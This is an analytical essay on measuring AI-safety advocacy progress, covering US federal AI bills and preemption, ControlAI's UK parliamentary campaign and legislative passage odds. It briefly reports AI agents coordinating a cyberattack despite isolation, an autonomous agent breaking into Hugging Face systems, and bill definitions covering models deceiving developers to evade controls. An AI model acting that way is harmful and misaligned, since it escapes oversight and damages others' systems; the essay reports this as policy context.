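Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits by federally licensed bodies. It also would have provided $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models. In return, states would have lost the power to enforce or pass laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people and companies use them.

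Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called the bill the most serious on AI safety so far. Several leading safety groups still rejected it because of its preemption clause, and ARI ran advertisements urging Trahan to oppose preemption.

Their main objection was that the clause would reach far beyond catastrophic risk. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that development and use are hard to separate, because only the developer can change a model's core behavior. For example, if a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm, a company may have to retrain its model, and a court might then treat the law as regulating development.

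Bullock's legal analysis supports much of this. He thinks courts would probably judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its label. The Supreme Court did this in *National Meat Association v. Harris* when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law shielded from state regulation. On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of AI laws in Texas and Colorado, and perhaps many states' rules on chatbots for children. Some supporters of a deal read the clause more narrowly. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, objects that the two sides did not even agree on what trade was being offered.

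The draft would also have stopped states from passing new development laws until about 2029, when models may be much more dangerous. ARI said this would turn the existing floor for state legislation into a ceiling. A letter from 203 state lawmakers, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". ARI also thought the federal rules offered in exchange were weak, with no substantive requirements for model safety. This was a little harsh, since auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate. But the draft did not clearly require the company to fix the problems they found, though a Trahan aide told Transformer that the final bill would.

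In *The Flood*, an essay on AI safety money in American politics, Anton Leicht attributes the refusal to two tactical bets. Safety groups expected to get better terms later because public concern about AI was growing. They were also committed to the broad alliance of groups, including labour unions and child safety groups, that had defeated the 2025 moratorium. Those allies had little reason to give up state laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk. The head of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that any attempt to tie the states' hands was unacceptable.

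Leicht, who liked the draft, calls both bets reasonable but damaging. He suspects that the groups' hostility scared off co-sponsors and led sympathetic politicians to reject the bill without studying it. He worries more that what happened to Trahan will discourage the next politician who wants to propose an unusual compromise on AI safety.

The immediate damage was probably small. Leicht himself thinks the bill would almost certainly have failed anyway, and Transformer reported opposition from House Democrats and doubts among Republican leaders. The larger damage is hard to measure, but it did not stop the two sponsors from returning with the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later.

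The new bill was better for the safety groups in some ways. Its preemption clause covered three named subjects and exempted laws protecting minors, and developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But the clause would no longer expire after three years, and the office in charge would probably have fewer resources than CAISI would have had under the June draft. In November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force, and the elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress.

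So far, waiting has improved the terms on preemption. The refusal may have helped, although the sponsors had published a draft to collect objections and might have changed it anyway. Congress has not passed either version, and Transformer warned in June that the delay could do great harm.

### What a written minimum would have settled

The groups that rejected the June draft used different standards. The AFL-CIO opposed any preemption, which is an easy standard to apply. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is sensible but gives no method for weighing child safety laws against audits of frontier models. ARI said that it would never oppose a thoughtful framework merely for not going far enough, but readers couldn't tell from that which bills it would support.

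After the draft appeared, ARI published a proper minimum. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* lists six conditions that any federal framework must meet. Applying them to both versions of the bill gives these results:

| ARI's condition | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers alone do not set the standards | Met | Met |
| Government sets and enforces mandatory standards | Partly: no clear duty to act on an audit | Partly: companies weigh benefits against risks |
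| Models pass an evaluation before release | Not met | Not met: developers decide on release |
| A clear procedure exists for halting a dangerous model | Apparently not met | Met, through emergency orders |
| Independent checks, which government supplies at first | Partly: private auditors only | Partly: private auditors only |
| Preemption is narrow and applies only if the other five are met | Not met | Not met, though narrower |

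Both versions fail. If ARI had published this list in May, its refusal in June would have followed from its stated terms, and the sponsors would have known what to change. Leicht could have disputed specific conditions, such as the demand for an evaluation before release, instead of guessing at the group's tactics. Because the list came later, it cannot show what ARI would have accepted before the fight began.

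Another group could have chosen a lower minimum and reached a different answer. Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written, but he would have accepted what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which each federal duty displaces only state laws imposing the same kind of duty. The June draft fails that standard, while the FRONTIER Act comes close to meeting it if courts read its preemption clause as narrowly as its sponsors intend. Fortune's *Congress Needs an AI Framework Now* (2026) argues that the fight over state powers wastes political capital and that a framework should be judged by whether it improves oversight of advanced AI. The June draft might well pass that test, although a fair version of the test would have to subtract the state oversight that the draft removed.

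A minimum of this kind should cover timing as well as content. ARI complained that the FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws immediately, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. A group could guard against such a gap by requiring that each state duty stay in force until the federal duty replacing it takes effect.

If legislators know the minimum a group will accept, they have little reason to offer more. The group can avoid this by giving the document that states its minimum to its board and main donors before negotiations begin, and publishing it afterwards. The donors can then check whether the group kept to its terms. If the group changed them during the talks, it should have to explain what it had learned.

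## Judging early signs: meetings, signatures and public statements

Once an advocacy group has written down the policy it wants, getting lawmakers to take it up can take years. Until one of them introduces a bill, donors can see only smaller signs of progress. A sign is more informative if the lawmaker had to give up time, reputation or goodwill with party leaders, because lawmakers who barely care about the subject will mostly do only what requires no sacrifice.

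ControlAI's campaign in the UK Parliament has produced every kind of early sign. Most of the figures on the campaign come from a study that lgonza and a co-author posted in 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They declare a conflict of interest, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft of the study. The table ranks the signs from least to most demanding.

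| Sign | What it costs the lawmaker | ControlAI's results in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting held | A little time, in private | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 |
| Statement signed | Some reputation, because the name is public | 125 signatories by May 2026 |
| Speech or question | Preparation, and a position on the official record | Two House of Lords debates in January 2026, and repeated questions to ministers |
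| Amendment tabled | Support for specific legal text, often against the government's wishes | One, from an MP with 11 co-sponsors, in March 2026 |
| Bill sponsored | A scarce slot in the timetable, and a lasting link to the proposal | One, from the same MP, in September 2026 |

The order is rough. The first MP to sign a statement about human extinction probably took a bigger risk than the fiftieth MP to ask a question about it. A sign that takes more effort or risk also does not always bring a law closer. A private member's bill takes more effort than an amendment to a government bill and hardly ever passes, whereas the amendment can become law within months if ministers accept it.

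### How ControlAI gathered its signatures

ControlAI's staff write to parliamentarians they do not know and brief those who agree to meet. They ask each one to sign the campaign statement, then speak publicly, then act in Parliament. They started with no contacts. The organisation had between 9 and 15 staff during this period, and about three of them worked on UK parliamentarians.

Leticia García Martínez leads the work she describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Of her 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 were with the parliamentarian in person and 14 with staff alone. The first few supporters were the hardest to win. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". After 40 or 50 people had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and meetings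 became easier to get.

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The study's conversion rate of about 48.5 per cent covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when they were briefed. That rate would yield about 78 signatures from 160 meetings, so more than a third of the signatories probably signed without a briefing or before one started. Support may have been spreading between colleagues, as García Martínez says, but some people may also have signed without learning much about the subject. Nor does the rate apply to the many parliamentarians who never agreed to meet, since they were probably less interested to begin with.

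The campaign's average speed depends on which start date is used. The study counts 16 months from December 2024, or almost eight signatures a month. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which gives about 20 months and six signatures a month. She also wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". That may have been true of speeches and questions, but signatures did not come in faster. The total passed 100 around December 2025 and reached 125 five months later. When the Labour MP Alex Sobel announced his bill on superintelligence, he still put the coalition at "over 125".

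The speeches are better evidence than the signatures because some lawmakers went further than the statement required. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026), while the statement asks only for binding regulation. However, ControlAI was not the only group helping lawmakers. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for help in preparing (Parallel Parliament, 2025). García Martínez herself partly credits events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes.

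### The "kill switch" amendment

On 18 March 2026, Sobel tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting the computer networks behind essential services. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* gives the text and the sponsors. New clause 12 (NC12) would have let ministers write regulations giving themselves the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The emergency had to involve a compromised network, an AI system that contributed to the problem, and a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it.

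NC12 was weaker than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. It provided that regulations "may" create the shutdown power, so a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to create it. The firmest duties on ministers were to publish guidance and to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence.

Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent co-sponsored it. Including Sobel, that makes 12 MPs, compared with about 46 who had signed ControlAI's statement by May. Even if all 12 had signed the statement, only about a quarter of its MP signatories sponsored specific legal text.

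The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. Two Labour MPs who had not co-sponsored it, Melanie Ward and Luke Myer, spoke in favour of last-resort powers. Sobel said he would not push it to a vote and hoped the minister would consider adding it to the bill. The minister replied that the bill already let the government direct regulated organisations when a compromised network threatened national security, for instance by ordering one to isolate an AI model. That power would cover some of the same emergencies, but the minister did not offer the shutdown equipment, the drills or the regular reports.

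Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected all of them. NC12 would probably have lost too, but a vote would have shown which signatories were prepared to support it against the government. Sobel had a reason to avoid a vote, since forcing Labour colleagues to choose might have lost him allies. He asked the minister for a meeting instead.

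Losing a vote does not always end a cause, though. One of the defeated amendments, which won 162 votes, would have stopped Britain from sharing information for prosecutions with countries that could not guarantee a fair trial. In October, the government proposed limiting international information sharing under the bill to European partners and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That rule is different, but it would also restrict which countries Britain can share information with.

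The cyber bill left the Commons without NC12. By autumn it had reached report stage in the Lords, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

### The superintelligence bill

Sobel is the clearest example of the campaign working as intended. He signed the statement, then tabled an amendment, and on 8 September 2026 introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted.

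The bill is very unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* says private members' bills very rarely become law, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. The Commons normally reserves only 13 Fridays a session for them and gives priority to the 20 MPs who do best in a ballot. Opponents can often stop a bill by talking until time runs out. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) says MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness. The general success rate for private members' bills would overstate this bill's chances, because it includes uncontroversial bills that ministers support, and the government has refused to back this one.

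Introducing the bill is therefore strong evidence that Sobel is committed, but very weak evidence that Parliament will ban superintelligence. Sobel also led NC12, so the bill adds less to the evidence from NC12 than it might seem to. A donor would learn more if another MP led the next proposal, especially one from a different party.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

To find out whether 125 signatures was a good result, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They chose campaigns that varied in method, size and political setting. The table gives their figures and a monthly average calculated from them.

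| Campaign | Supporters and what they did | Time | Staff on parliamentary work | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians signed its statement | 16 months | About 3 | 7.8 |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians backed its Climate and Nature Bill | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs backed a referendum on the EU | 12 months | 3–5 | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs signed a motion | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 9.8 |
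| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs, at its peak, joined its caucus | 15 years | 3–5 | 0.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 politicians signed open letters | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 1.4 |
| Results UK | More than 375 parliamentarians joined its cross-party groups | 40 years | 6–8 | 0.8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors signed a pledge | 2 months | 1–3 | 576 |
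| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters made a pledge | 12 months | Unknown | Not comparable |

The figures support a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. The Big Ask gathered parliamentary supporters faster, and the People's Pledge was about as fast. ControlAI's total also includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. It gained about three MPs a month, the same as Zero Hour and less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. For each month of staff time, ControlAI gained about 2.6 signatures and Zero Hour gained between 1.9 and 3.7, though Zero Hour also had about 75,000 registered supporters to help it.

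ControlAI had a harder subject. When it started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. When the People's Pledge began, 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI's result is therefore good for a team of three, though not a record.

The study groups very different commitments together. It rates signing an early day motion, a formal way for MPs to register an opinion, as a low commitment, and publicly backing specific legislation as a high one. It also rates signing ControlAI's statement as high, although the statement names no legislation. That rating has some basis, because the word "extinction" made signing risky for the first supporters. But the study gives the same rating to Zero Hour, whose supporters backed an actual bill.

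All eight campaigns are also well known and relatively successful. If anything, this sets a higher standard for ControlAI in the comparison of speed. But because the sample leaves out obscure failures, it cannot show how often a long list of signatures leads to a law.

The Big Ask is the most encouraging case. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 to demand a binding climate law, which no country then had. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and 412 MPs, or 64 per cent of the Commons, signed a motion calling for such a law. The government announced a Climate Change Bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in November 2008. By comparison, the MPs backing ControlAI make up about 7 per cent of the Commons. Zero Hour has the support of 192 MPs, about 30 per cent, and its bill has not become law.

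The study does not measure whether any of ControlAI's work changed the law or made a change more likely, and it acknowledges that much about this remains to be seen. It still concludes that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. The study reports staff numbers and signatures, but supporting that conclusion would require knowing what the campaign cost, how much it raised the chance of a law, and how much the law would reduce the risk.

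### What happens when counts become targets

Signatures are most informative when nobody is rewarded for collecting them. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026), centred an appeal to donors on several counts: more than 110 UK lawmakers supporting the campaign, about half of those briefed signing up, two parliamentary debates, and over 160,000 messages from constituents in Britain and the United States. A group that relies on such figures to raise money has reasons to increase them in ways that do little for its cause.

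An advocacy group could collect more signatures by approaching people who are easy to persuade instead of people with power over the law. Members of the devolved legislatures make up a quarter of ControlAI's signatories, yet they cannot vote on bills at Westminster. A group could also raise its conversion rate by meeting only sympathetic politicians, or make its statement so mild that signing it commits nobody to anything. There is no sign that ControlAI did these things on purpose, and it kept the word "extinction" against its advisers' advice. But a donor looking only at the total number of signatories could not tell whether a group had used these tactics.

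A large amount of activity can also produce little at the next step. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, and the study estimates that these directly produced between 5 and 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

Running totals also leave out losses. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 general election, according to the study's text, but a list of everyone who had ever signed would have shown no decline.

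Descriptions of early signs can also overstate progress. The study says that the tabling of NC12 was the first time Parliament had "considered" binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk, but adds in the same sentence that the House had not yet considered the amendment.

### Tests that are harder to inflate

The simplest check is to ask signatories for something that costs more. An advocate can go back to each one and ask them to:

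- sponsor or co-sponsor a named bill or amendment;
- promise to vote for it if there is a vote;
- vote for it even if their party tells them not to.

The group should report how many politicians it asked and how many refused, as well as how many agreed. ControlAI's conversion rate, about one in two, shows why this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the politicians it briefed would defy their party over superintelligence, and that all of them signed. They would still be only about a fifth of those who signed after a briefing, and the list would not distinguish them from the rest. Finding the real share would require asking politicians for something more demanding than a signature.

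A donor could use the cyber bill to run this test on peers. About 46 peers had signed the statement by May, and the bill then spent the summer and autumn in the Lords. The donor could ask ControlAI how many of those peers it had asked to support the terms of NC12 there, and how many did.

Donors should also compare access to backbenchers with access to ministers, because ministers control most of the Commons timetable. The study counted at least 530 documented meetings on AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. More than 50 organisations shared the 530 meetings, an average of about ten each or fewer, but Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 at the science department alone. The records leave out meetings with ministers' advisers, and ControlAI briefed the Prime Minister's office, so the true gap may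 be different. The recorded gap is still large enough that another 50 backbench signatures might matter less than a few meetings with the minister responsible for AI.

Changes in what ministers say are a better sign than either kind of access. *Artificial Intelligence* (Westminster Brief, 2026) reports that when peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to a planned "regulation for growth" bill and the work of the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. By September, Figueiredo reported, the government was exploring narrower measures on national security. On 19 October it tabled its own amendment to the cyber bill on AI-related incidents. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the amendment as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems.

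This was real movement towards binding rules, and ControlAI's campaign may have helped. But a cyberattack in July is an obvious alternative explanation. Hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated to carry it out, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links the attack to amendments from Lord Tarassenko that would have given the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Powers to inspect and test are also different from the shutdown power in NC12.

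## Judging a bill's progress from draft to signature

An advocate can compare a bill in the US Congress with tens of thousands of earlier ones, most of which died in committee without a vote. The best evidence that a bill will do better comes from the few people who control the committee, the floor schedule and the final text.

### The odds at each stage

According to Congress.gov, members introduced about 16,000 bills in the 118th Congress (2023 to 2024), and 274 of them, or about 1.7 per cent, became public laws. Earlier Congresses enacted a larger share. *Predicting and Understanding Law-making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (John Nay, 2017) reports 2,513 enactments among nearly 70,000 bills introduced from 2001 to 2015, or about 3.6 per cent.

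According to GovTrack, an independent site that follows legislation, 11 to 15 per cent of bills in the early 2010s got past committee and about 3 per cent became law. On those figures, a bill that got past committee had a 20 to 27 per cent chance of becoming law.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 per cent of bills leave committee, 60 per cent of those pass the chamber where they started, and 50 per cent of those become law. Then 3 per cent of all bills become law.

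| Stage the bill has reached | Calculation | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 | 3% |
| Reported by committee | 0.60 × 0.50 | 30% |
| Passed by one chamber | 0.50 | 50% |

Leaving committee multiplies a bill's chances of becoming law by ten, while passing the first chamber less than doubles them. A donor who hears that a bill is "moving" should ask whether a committee has voted on it.

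Real passage rates are averages over very different bills. Many new laws do something as uncontroversial as naming a post office, so a bill that regulates a powerful industry probably starts with worse odds than average. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted AI law as of 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It makes online platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones.

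How much a committee vote means also depends on how much time is left in the Congress. A vote in the first spring leaves more than a year for the remaining steps, while one in the final December leaves a few weeks.

### What predicts survival

In *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (2012), Tae Yano, Noah Smith and John Wilkerson tried to predict which House bills would get out of committee. They first used facts about the sponsor, such as whether the member belonged to the majority party and sat on the committee considering the bill. This worked better than assuming that every bill would die, an assumption that is right about seven times in eight. Adding the bill's wording improved the predictions further.

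In *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress*, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman (2014) scored members by how far their bills progressed. Majority-party members scored higher than minority members. Committee chairs, who decide which bills their committees consider, did especially well.

Support from the other party also helps. *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2023) found that members who attract more cosponsors from the opposing party get more of their bills through, whether or not their own party is in control.

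Nay tested whether a bill's text or its political context, such as the sponsor's party, better predicted whether it would become law. Context was more accurate when a bill was introduced, but text was more accurate when the latest version of each bill was used. One likely reason is that Congress rarely revises a bill that isn't advancing, so a new version is a sign of progress.

These are correlations, and recruiting a cosponsor from the other party probably raises a bill's chances by less than the averages suggest. Lawmakers try harder to find such cosponsors for the bills they most want to pass, and members of both parties readily cosponsor bills that were going to pass anyway.

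### Text that passes inside another bill

A bill can fail to pass on its own while its text becomes law as part of another bill. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call such bills hitchhikers. They found that more Senate bills became law by hitchhiking on House bills than by passing on their own. Counting hitchhikers also gave more credit to members outside the majority party and its leadership.

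To extend the invented example, suppose that 3 of every 100 introduced bills pass on their own and another 4 pass inside larger bills. The real success rate is then 7 per cent, and an ordinary count of enacted bills misses 4 of the 7 successes.

Researchers find hitchhikers by matching text. Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp (2015) did this for the Affordable Care Act in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, using an algorithm that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It finds the most similar passages in two bills, even when they differ by small insertions or changes of wording. The researchers then have to set aside the stock phrases that appear in most bills, because those matches carry no information about policy.

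Text matching shows that wording reappeared, but not who wrote it first. Two bills may share a paragraph because the same lobbyist gave it to both sponsors. The method can also miss an idea that a committee's lawyers have put into new words. A near-perfect match can hide a decisive change, such as "may" in place of "shall" or a higher threshold, so someone still has to read the passage.

Following a bill only by its number can mislead, as a December 2026 law on data centres shows. In September, the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have told state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. The bill then failed in the Senate on a vote of 57 to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). An advocate following only that bill would have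 recorded a failure. But on 3 December, President Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy projects. Under that law, federal regulators will require new data centres either to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power sources, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

The permitting law was also hard to find by number. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) explains that senators put it into H.R. 2347, a tax bill the House had already passed. The two data-centre measures have similar aims but work differently, and only comparing their full texts could show whether any of the earlier bill's language survived.

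### The June draft and its division into separate bills

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, was 269 pages long. Its rules for frontier developers filled only part of one of its four titles. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the draft would also have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. It would have renewed until 2035 a law on sharing information about cyberattacks, given researchers access to public computing resources, and paid for AI teaching in schools and community colleges.

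This breadth gave many lawmakers something to support, but a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split the legislation up instead. The article first says that eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but later describes eleven bills spread across several committees, of which the Science Committee approved its share. On either account, none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

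The committee votes were progress for the research and education parts of the draft. They were very weak evidence that the safety rules were advancing, because those rules were in a separate bill that had gone mainly to a different committee. An advocate for frontier AI regulation could not fairly count each of the eleven approved bills as a step towards it.

### What the FRONTIER Act contains

Obernolte introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By then, the sponsors had spent seven weeks revising the rules in response to comments. The table gives some of the main changes.

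| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Government overseer | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors for all large developers | A yearly compliance audit for large developers; continuing assessment by a licensed body for the very largest |
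| Power to suspend a dangerous model | None in the summary | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Employees who report violations | Protection from retaliation, with double back pay | None in the summary |

The very largest developers are defined as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether its precautions were adequate. If this body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

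The bill summary from Rep. Trahan's office also explains how a company could challenge an emergency order. It could ask for a rapid hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the publication or audit rules, and wilful defiance would be a crime. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

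Smaller frontier developers would have lighter duties. They would publish a report on each new model's abilities, intended uses and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Such incidents include the theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

### A bill with good prospects on paper

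The FRONTIER Act did well on every predictor in the research. Obernolte belonged to the majority party and chaired the House Republican Policy Committee, a leadership post. He and Trahan both sat on Energy and Commerce, the main committee considering the bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and at least nine organisations had praised it by late July. Public Knowledge, a consumer group focused on technology, also backed it. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Trahan called that support critical to broadening the coalition.

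Obernolte was "cautiously optimistic" about getting something signed by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*. He planned to combine the FRONTIER Act with other bills. In September, Saxena reports, he told a broadband industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the combined bill could be eligible for a floor vote in December.

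That schedule has slipped. By early December there was no sign that the hearing had taken place, and the committee had not marked up the bill. In a September letter, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, but members of the minority cannot make a Speaker do either.

The bill was also changing. Trahan's outline of 19 November, which came after the midterms, would let stronger state laws survive, as the safety groups had wanted. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan was considering going ahead without Obernolte.

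As of early December, the FRONTIER Act was in committee, and there was an outline of a replacement but no published text. The Act is very unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in January.

Whether the bill has moved forwards or backwards depends on what an advocate wanted from it. Advocates who wanted the July bill are probably further from getting it, because its two main sponsors no longer agree on the text. Those who wanted federal rules that leave stronger state laws alone may be closer, because Trahan will be in the majority from January. But without Obernolte the bill would lose its best-known Republican supporter, and it will need Republican votes in the Senate. If the president vetoed it, supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it would be hard to get that many without weakening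 the rules.

Trahan's bill also has competition from Representative Ted Lieu, who holds House Democrats' fourth-highest elected post and is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. He has already introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, and wants Congress to pass it before January. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Lieu's seniority could help frontier AI legislation get a vote, though not necessarily Trahan's bill.

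### Chip exports and the defence bill

Three measures to keep advanced AI technology from China have got much further by a different route. Their supporters have tried to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for at least half a century.

The best known is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. At that point, the invented odds above would have given it about a 30 per cent chance. But the defence bill that the House later passed contained no comparable limits on chip exports, and in late November such limits were still only a proposed amendment in the Senate.

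Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, then both backed adding chip limits to the final bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December.

Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December. According to Eastland's sources, it contains:

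- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres;
- the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad;
- the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips.

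The sources described the changes to the MATCH Act as minimal, but at least one helps the industry. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, from servicing restricted equipment in China. The revised version would let them do it with US permission. The bill would also have American officials negotiate with allies before the government imposed controls on foreign companies.

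Accounts of the AI OVERWATCH Act differ on how long its ban would last. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version with a permanent one. The bill as introduced was milder than either version and would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. An advocate who recorded only that the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the defence bill would not know which of these policies was about to become law.

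The measures still have a far better chance of becoming law than the FRONTIER Act. To use invented figures again, if the defence bill has a 95 per cent chance of becoming law and a measure has an 85 per cent chance of staying in it, the measure has about an 81 per cent chance of becoming law. The 85 per cent figure is the uncertain one. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful effort to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, from that year's defence bill. Such removals usually happen in late negotiations, which this year's measures appear to have survived. Trump has also repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips.

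Some of this momentum came from events that no advocate planned. But the measures had been in progress for months, so their text was ready to attach when the opportunity came.

### Weak and strong signs

A new bill is the easiest sign of progress to produce. Any member of Congress can introduce one, and some do so mainly to show voters where they stand, with what congressional staff call messaging bills. A sponsor who wants a bill to become law usually seeks support from the committee's majority and accepts changes to get it.

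The text can also show how closely a bill fits the problem its sponsors describe. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

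Hearings attract attention but commit nobody to a vote. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on national television on 3 December. Shortly before that, Scott had privately approved including the chip measures in the defence bill, which was more important for the measures than the hearing. A hearing is a better sign if the committee has also scheduled a markup.

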